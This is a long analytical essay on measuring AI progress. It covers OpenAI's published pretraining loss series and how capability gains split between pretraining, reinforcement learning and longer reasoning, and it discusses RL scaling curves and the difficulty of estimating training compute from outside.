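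The contrast is starker over a longer period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On the public index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, and Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 at 152. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

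The timing also suggests that better pretraining does not explain the gains. The best scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, broke this down by company and found that the acceleration was all OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores kept to their old trend in 2024, then accelerated by a similar amount in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did later. The data for each company are sparse, and many people instead credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration. But neither explanation attributes OpenAI's 2024 acceleration to better pretraining, and the loss series shows no sign of such an improvement.

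Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a constrained setting. If pretraining had driven the acceleration elsewhere, progress on WeirdML would probably have accelerated too, since better prediction tends to help with most tasks. However, this is only one benchmark, and Epoch AI also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long chains of thought all arrived within the same few months.

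### What a flat loss can hide

OpenAI may have improved its pretraining methods over these three years even though the losses stayed flat. Developers can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, rather than to reach a lower loss. A series of losses without model sizes or training compute would not show that improvement. OpenAI might also have made its models better at predicting other kinds of text, such as mathematics, without much effect on their loss on its own code.

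Reinforcement learning also builds on the pretrained model, since a model can learn from its own attempts only if some of them succeed. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. If he is right, we can't cleanly divide o1's score between pretraining and what came after. We can say only that something other than pretraining changed between GPT-4o and o1.

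People disagree about how much further post-training can improve a given base model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also consider it unclear to what extent better pretraining is needed. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows that one base, or two very similar ones, could support a large improvement, but it doesn't show where such improvements would stop.

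### How much pretraining would have matched o1?

o1's gain over GPT-4o can also be expressed as how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it. Epoch AI calls this a compute-equivalent gain. In its comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using on the order of ten times the pretraining compute, on the kinds of task that reasoning training targets.

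To make an estimate of this kind, one first collects models without reasoning training and plots their scores against their pretraining compute. One then fits an S-shaped curve, and reads off how much compute would bring an ordinary model to the reasoning model's score. If C is pretraining compute and s is the score as a fraction, a simple version of the curve is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b · log₁₀ C

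The compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(Δ/b), where Δ is the change in the left-hand side. Δ is about 1.29 for GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 48% to 77%, and about 2.94 for MATH.

Because the slope b is in the exponent, small errors in it can greatly change the compute estimate. With a slope of 1.3, the gain on GPQA Diamond is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute, and the gain on MATH to a 180-fold increase. With a slope of 2, the increases are about 4-fold and 30-fold. (These slopes are only for illustration, and each benchmark has its own.) The slope is hard to estimate because there are few models to use, and developers who used more compute usually also had better data and methods, which makes compute look more effective than it is. Scores near 100% make the estimate even less reliable, because the curve is nearly flat there and a couple of percentage points can change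 the result severalfold.

The loss figures allow a separate rough check. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points with a 0.028 reduction in loss. At that rate, o1's 15.5-point gain would have needed a reduction of about 0.043, to a base model loss near 0.86. None of OpenAI's published models had such a low loss before 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute GPT-4.5 took, but if it took ten times as much as GPT-4o, with equally good methods, then matching o1 would have taken 10^1.55, or about 35 times as much as GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 took five times as much, matching o1 would have taken 12 times as much.

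So a multiplier on the order of ten is reasonable, but it could be anything from a few to well over a hundred, depending on the task. Ten agrees fairly well with the 5 to 20 times that Heim and Koessler cited for post-training enhancements. On a benchmark such as WeirdML V2, the multiplier could be much smaller than on competition mathematics.

### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz describes a huge drop in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next model, which is internal. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the internal model. The lines met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change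 and 17% a year after it.

The sevenfold ratio is less certain than the two rates suggest. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The earlier rate is so close to zero that small changes to it alter the ratio a lot. It also averages the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the near-standstill that followed. The later rate is based on less than a year of models. Still, the fall from around 0.90 to below 0.80 in that time is far larger than any earlier fall in OpenAI's series since GPT-4.

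People disagree about why it happened. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, the company could then use its accumulated compute for one or more larger runs. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which was enough time, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report.

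Anthropic's series gives this explanation some support. METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. It suggested that part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A company that had stalled would show a sharp break like OpenAI's when it recovered. But a recovery at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic sped up too. If both companies did speed up, there was probably also a common cause, such as more compute or AI systems that help with research. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in pretraining methods as early as 2027. If he is right, the largest effect of AI's help with research is still to come.

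### Why didn't capability speed up too?

The two public-facing measures of capability that METR checked, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own Capability Index, show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. This is surprising because, at the conversion rate from GPT-4.5, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year should raise scores by about 56 points a year, whereas the frontier trend was 16.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 the following June, a gain of roughly 14 points a year.

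On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a research note, which they had reviewed less thoroughly than METR's full reports. In their view, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gets better at using tokens will score higher on benchmarks even if its base model stays the same. Models can use tokens flexibly on the two indices, so their scores reflect both abilities. OpenAI could have improved mostly at using tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mostly at prediction in 2026, while total capability rose steadily.

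This accounts well for the first period, when scores rose while loss stayed flat, but less well for the second. Even if OpenAI's models had stopped getting better at using tokens, lower loss alone should have raised their scores much faster than the old trend, if a given reduction still helped as much as it had for GPT-4.5. So the same reduction in loss probably raised scores less in 2026 than in early 2025. One possible reason is that the best models now solve nearly every problem in many benchmarks, which leaves them less room to pull ahead. Another is that the loss figures overstate how much the models improved.

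### Is the fall partly an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. His main concern is that the test text is all code. Recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's codebase even if they became no better at predicting anything else. Raschka gives deciding how much code to put in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining, and that decision would directly affect this measure. A fixed test set can also become easier over time, because newer training data contains more public discussion of the same libraries and techniques.

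Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set mainly adds noise, which could easily account for the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 but is unlikely to account for a drop of more than 0.1 across several models in a row. Noise could not rule out Ord's explanation either, because a bias towards code would affect every recent model in the same direction.

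The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also have distorted the series. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 900 for both. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other's cuts it into 950 longer tokens, its loss is about 0.95.

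Newer tokenizers generally use longer tokens. If OpenAI's new one split its code into 5% fewer tokens and the company made no correction, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. Pretraining would then have improved noticeably between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without the series showing it. This would weaken Mowshowitz's conclusion about the whole period from GPT-4 onwards, but not the comparison of GPT-4o with o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, as long as those models share a tokenizer. A tokenizer change could explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI had switched to much shorter tokens, and nobody has suggested that it did.

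The best test of these concerns comes from models with downloadable weights. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the base-model loss of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He corrected for tokenizers and used only text from after the models' training data ended. Losses on his three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous data) correlated strongly, so measuring loss on code was not misleading for these models. However, each mixture contained three datasets, and losses on single datasets sometimes agreed less well. Ord's objection is therefore weaker but still stands, because OpenAI used only one codebase.

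Ivanov mainly wanted to measure how much models improve when their loss doesn't. He fitted the capability index as a linear function of loss and release date, and the fit was close (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their annual gain (confidence interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss.

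This estimate attributes much more of the gains to pretraining than OpenAI's series does for 2023 to 2025. The difference in samples may explain some of the gap. All 19 of Ivanov's models are reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, which was the largest single gain at OpenAI. His sample also includes models from 2026, by which time OpenAI's pretraining was improving again. The regression can also overstate pretraining's contribution, because a developer that is good at pretraining is likely to be good at post-training as well. Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to closed frontier models. I find it plausible that pretraining's share of progress really has varied this much, from next to nothing at one company for two years to perhaps half across open models.

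### Lower loss doesn't have to mean more compute

Pretraining clearly matters again at OpenAI, though it may never have stopped mattering. But this doesn't make pretraining FLOP a measure of progress again, because a developer can also lower a model's loss without using more compute, through cleaner data, a better architecture or a better training recipe.

The 2020 scaling law can illustrate the ambiguity. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, reducing GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes (0.91/0.76)^20, or about 37, times as much compute with methods held fixed. The same improvement could come from GPT-4's compute with methods 37 times as efficient, or from six times the compute with methods six times as efficient. Nobody has shown that the old exponent applies to loss on OpenAI's codebase, so the 37 is only an example. But under any such law, loss depends on the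 product of compute and efficiency, while a FLOP count measures only compute.

There is some reason to think that greater compute efficiency explains much of the progress since 2023. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better guide than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw's account of OpenAI's recovery involves both efficiency and compute, since two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused compute would have arrived together.

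A chart of loss against training compute could separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods and data. More compute would explain the fall in loss if OpenAI's 2026 models lay further along the same curve as its earlier ones, while better methods and data would explain it if they lay below that curve. Raschka asked for this chart on the day OpenAI published its figures, but both companies' charts plot loss against time.

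## Do the gains come from reinforcement learning itself or from thinking longer?

Developers use compute for reinforcement learning (RL) once, during training, and every later use of the model can benefit from it. Longer reasoning uses extra compute on every question, so the two need different measures. If RL makes models better at any given answer length, adding RL compute to pretraining compute would restore much of the old measure's usefulness. If models improve mainly by writing longer answers, no measure of training compute will capture the gain, and a capability score means little without the amount of inference compute used to achieve it.

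Toby Ord has argued that most of the gain comes from longer answers, and that RL compute yields little improvement for the amount used. His evidence is public but limited, because developers rarely publish their training curves.

### One model at equal answer length

In October 2025, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Like Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI before him, he assumed that Anthropic had built it from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("Claude 3.6"). He plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens in the answers, on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning model's scores at different token budgets fell close to a straight line, and the older model's score lay slightly below it. The vertical gap between the older model's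 score and the line is what RL added at equal answer length, and the rest of the gain came from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg had credited about half of the gain to each source because they counted all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its reasoning mode off as an effect of training. But even with that mode off, it wrote about twice as much as the older model, as they had noted.

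Ord's split measures how much of the gain a user has to pay for on every question, not how much would remain without RL. The older model probably could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, since models without reasoning training gain little from being told to think for longer. If its MATH score would have stayed flat with the extra tokens, removing the long answers would lose 28 of the 34 points, and removing RL would lose all 34. Ord agrees that RL made the longer answers useful. Because the two contributions multiply each other, the percentage credited to each depends on which is added first.

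Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Josh You of Epoch AI had both objected to Ord's earlier writing on this subject. Hendrycks argued that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You argued that the jump in answer length was a one-off and that later gains would come from more RL. The table supports Hendrycks in that RL does improve results, though 4 to 9 points is not "much" compared with the rest of the gains. It can't be used to test Josh You's claim, which concerns later generations of reasoning models.

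### The slopes of o1's two charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and the other against compute per question. In both, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. OpenAI had removed the numbers from those axes, but a later version of the charts included relative values, which show that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

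Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the slopes. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A hundred is two factors of ten, so:

- inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase
- RL: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, RL needs about 3.6 tenfold increases to gain the same 60 points, or roughly 4,300 times more compute. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope, which gives four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute.

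The rounding is defensible. A score can't rise above 100%, so the lines must be the middle of an S-shaped curve. Fitting such a curve to the same readings, by using ln(s / (1 − s)) in place of the score s, puts the increase in RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% at about 11,000 times. Ord also checked the figure against a chart from the launch of o3, on which RL compute rose 10,000-fold across o1 and o3 together and the score went from about 26% to 88%. A straight line through those readings gives an increase of about 7,400 times, and an S-shaped curve gives about 4,500. All these estimates are within a factor of three of each other, but they all use data from one company and one mathematics exam.

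If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, multiplying RL compute by r is worth as much as multiplying inference compute by √r. Ten times the RL compute should therefore be worth about three times the tokens. This matches Ord's finding that o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute, reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not said how much it used for GPT-5. Other improvements between the models would also have saved tokens, so the true return to RL could be even lower.

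These comparisons also show that more RL improves models at equal token budgets, as Hendrycks said. The threefold saving on every answer is large, and it was very cheap to get when RL compute was small. In Ord's example, raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds about 9% to the cost of training and cuts the cost of every answer by two-thirds. But once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5 for the same saving. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of his argument, Ord expected room for one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. A month later he allowed for one or two.

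He also estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times more RL. This estimate is much shakier because it combines two exchange rates, and the second magnifies small differences in the first. He took a hundredfold increase in pretraining to be worth a thousandfold increase in inference, then squared the thousand to convert inference into RL. In Jones's result for the board game Hex, ten times more training replaced fifteen times more search, so a hundredfold increase in training would replace only 225 times more search. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

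It isn't clear why the RL slope is so shallow. One possible reason is that rollouts get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times as many updates. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of updates would then gain half as much from a tenfold increase in compute as from a tenfold increase in updates. Ord points out that RL also gets very little information from each rollout, less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP as pretraining gets from text, but a constant disadvantage of this kind would shift the whole curve to the right without flattening it.

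Developers can limit this growth in thinking length. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL with a penalty on thinking time. On the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Later, its answers lengthened again and its performance rose further. RL with such a penalty can evidently improve how well a model uses each token, as well as increase how many tokens it can use.

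### How stable is the exchange rate?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account. It agrees that adding inference usually seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. It disagrees about how far one can generalise from o1.

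Its main objection is that slopes estimated from a few points on one company's charts may depend on details that outsiders can't see. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently at the time, because RL was such a small part of training costs. Developers have probably improved their algorithms and training tasks a good deal since then. Epoch AI points to experiments in which a newer RL method improved more than twice as much as GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, for each tenfold increase in compute. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. But doubling o1's RL slope would close the gap Ord measured between it and the inference slope, so the 10,000 figure is very sensitive to this kind of progress.

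The exchange rate also applies only where both curves are still rising. Epoch AI mentions tasks in METR's time-horizon suite that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference. For these tasks, more inference compute cannot replace the RL that made them possible. o1's charts could not have shown this, because the AIME problems were within reach of both methods.

Epoch AI also replies that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper each year, as smaller models catch up, models reason more concisely and chips improve. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10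 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

That estimate may be too high for real work. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on a larger model's outputs do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Falling prices make long reasoning affordable, but they also mean that a given number of tokens yields more capability every year, so a count of inference compute would go out of date in the same way as a count of training compute.

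### Training curves that level off

The experiments that Epoch AI cites come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at intervals during training, and fitted the average success rate R to the compute C with this curve:

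R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A better method can raise the ceiling or reach the same ceiling with less compute.

For ScaleRL, their best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, a run makes 50% of its total gain by C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes only four times more compute. o1's climb from 20% to 80% on an exam took thousands of times more compute, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Khatri and colleagues measured the share of one run's own gain, on problems like those it trained on. Still, such a large difference suggests that the slope depends heavily on the set-up.

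To test their predictions, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run, then let the run continue. A fit to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run closely predicted its performance up to 100,000 hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted performance up to 45,000 hours. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02. These predictions are good, but they extend to only two or three times the fitted compute. Ord's argument and most forecasts need curves that hold as compute grows by factors of hundreds or thousands.

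If performance has a ceiling, extending a straight line from the steep part of the curve will eventually overestimate it. Some methods that looked better at small budgets also had lower ceilings and fell behind later. But each ceiling applies only to one combination of model, data and method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the final level. The mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used. A developer whose run has levelled off can therefore raise the ceiling by changing the model, data or method, and forecasters can't tell from past runs how many such improvements remain.

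Studies from 2026 have not settled how soon gains from RL start to flatten. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports gains that stayed log-linear, meaning a constant gain for each doubling of training, over thousands of steps. Its model started RL without having seen any examples of long reasoning. Meta shows similar straight lines for Muse Spark, but plots them against training steps, and later steps use more compute if the rollouts have grown longer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both straight lines and S-shaped curves. They found that how reliably the fits predicted later performance varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

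Whether a curve bends also depends on how performance is scored. A success rate has to level off because it can't exceed 100%, but a rating that compares players has no upper limit. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL outside language models, used an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating rose log-linearly with compute, and the trend could be extrapolated over two orders of magnitude.

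Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give a reason for caution about ceilings: one can't estimate a ceiling reliably until the run has begun to saturate. They fitted a straight line to the part before that, and asked how pretraining changes it. They trained small language models, with 5 million to a billion parameters, on records of human chess games, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Their law has the form

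score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

where f is higher for models with lower loss, and the slope g is larger for models pretrained on more tokens. At the highest level of RL compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss almost exactly reproduced their ranking after RL (a rank correlation of 0.99 in size). The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

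This helps to explain how OpenAI's scores could rise so much from GPT-4o to o3 while pretraining loss barely changed. Loss predicts the final score well among models that have had the same amount of RL, but o3 had far more than GPT-4o. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL also grew with the total budget, from about 20% to 28% over the range modelled, so counting only pretraining compute would miss a larger share of the total as budgets grew. The largest budgets in those experiments were around 10^21 FLOP, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, and nobody has published a comparable study at frontier scale.

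### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, pretraining sets the limit of what the model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods then in use. They compared open models before and after RL by their coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. During one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from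 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

They also found that the models trained with reinforcement learning solved almost no problems that the base models never solved. In a test on only two problems, the base models assigned a high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, models that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning did solve problems that their base models could not.

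In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that coverage counts correct answers reached by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with many attempts can reach the right one through bad reasoning. They used another model to check the reasoning and counted only solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

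However, luck can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a program can hardly pass all its tests by chance. They also read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in an easy set and for 5 of 6 in the AIME. These hand-checked samples are small, and Wen and colleagues used an automatic judge for their samples, so neither side has settled how much guessing inflates the base models' scores.

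Later experiments suggest that the effect varies with the task. Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts per problem and found, as Yue and colleagues had, that RL mostly reduced coverage in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. Adding some programming problems to the training data reversed RL's effect on a set of programming contests. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the base model would never have used it.

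Shen and colleagues tracked the probability of each move in chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This could explain why coverage often fails to improve, since the model may lose the ability to solve some problems as it gains the ability to solve others.

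When a task has many steps, strengthening old abilities is hard to distinguish from creating new ones. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It will complete the whole task about once in 4.5 million attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 95% a step, it will succeed about 21% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no realistic number of samples would have shown that it could do the whole task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RL improves solvable sub-tasks and so builds reasoning paths that the base model lacked. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and found that models trained with RL went on to solve larger problems, with solution structures they had not seen in training.

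RL could not teach a model the 30-step task directly, because the model would almost never succeed and so would almost never be rewarded. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this on three small models. Some could reliably carry out every separate step but still learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps, RL brought large gains. Developers can also start with easier problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that solved every problem in one family of synthetic puzzles after training in stages.

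RL does much worse when the model lacks the steps themselves. *OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models trained on certain kinds of math problems could solve others that required a different strategy. RL raised success on one familiar kind by nearly 70 percentage points, from a baseline of 13%, but in most settings success on the unfamiliar kinds stayed near zero. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that models fail to learn some problems even though they sometimes solve them and earn the reward.

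Qu concludes that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If it can produce whole solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it can do only the separate steps, RL can sometimes teach it to combine them. If it can't do the steps, it first needs more pretraining or worked examples. Pretraining therefore limits what RL can achieve, but the limit is hard to predict because it depends on which skills the model learned from its pretraining data, and two models with the same pretraining FLOP can differ in those skills. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and short, checkable problems. A base model's coverage would be hardest to measure on the long tasks where frontier models have improved most.

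## How much compute goes to each stage, and can outsiders still estimate it?

Published figures for reinforcement learning (RL) compute range from under 0.01% to more than 100% of pretraining compute. Some of this spread exists because developers train in very different ways, and some because RL compute is hard to measure from outside. Outsiders can estimate pretraining compute to within a factor of two or three from a few facts, but estimating RL compute requires more facts, and developers disclose fewer of them.

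### Two ways to estimate a training run

Outsiders can estimate a training run's compute with the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens, or they can multiply the chip time by the chips' rated speed and a guess at utilisation, the fraction of that speed the run achieves. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to compare the two methods. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. The run took 2,664,000 chip-hours on H800s, which at full 16-bit speed would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilisation was about 35%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for pretraining on these chips. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and used that range would have estimated 1.4 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is good enough for most purposes.

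Both methods work less well for RL. Counting the operations requires the total number of tokens in the rollouts, which is training steps times problems per step times rollouts per problem times average rollout length. A developer can change any of these by a factor of ten without disclosing it. Even for R1-Zero, a model from an unusually open company, Epoch AI's first estimate assumed about a hundred times too many rollouts.

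The hardware method doesn't require the number of rollouts, but it does require the utilisation, which is low in RL because the model spends most of its time generating rollouts one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 chip hours, which would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at full utilisation, but the published batch sizes imply only 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Utilisation was therefore about 2 to 4%, within the appendix's range but below the main text's. That may be too low for 2026, because this was one early run and developers have had good reason to improve utilisation since.

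Numerical precision adds another factor of two to the uncertainty, because an H100 chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and each counts as one FLOP. This matters most when the only clue is a budget. In early 2025 Anthropic sent a writer a correction, reproduced in Willison (2025), saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. If the run cost $40 million at $4 per chip hour, with 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, it took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it cost $80 million at $2 per chip hour, with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, it took about 1.4 × 10^26. The budget alone therefore leaves a thirteenfold range, though Anthropic's second statement rules out the top of it.

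The boundaries between stages are also unclear. Many developers fine-tune a model on worked reasoning before RL starts, and Epoch AI considers it ambiguous whether this counts as reasoning training. Some resume pretraining on an existing model, so several releases share most of their compute. Developers could also add next-token prediction to the RL stage. Kaplan expects this to be one of their responses to a cap on pretraining, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his December article.

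### Estimates for particular models

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10^19 FLOP | under 0.01% | average rollout length |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.2 to 0.5% | average rollout length |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 FLOP, perhaps much less | under 1% | utilisation |
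| o1 (OpenAI) | undisclosed | under 10%, as a guess | almost everything |
| o3 (OpenAI) | about 10 times o1's | unknown | o1's own figure |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | undisclosed | about equal | what xAI counted |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | undisclosed | over 100%, for all post-training | size of the base model |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | under 10^26 FLOP, pretraining included | unknown | how the total divides |

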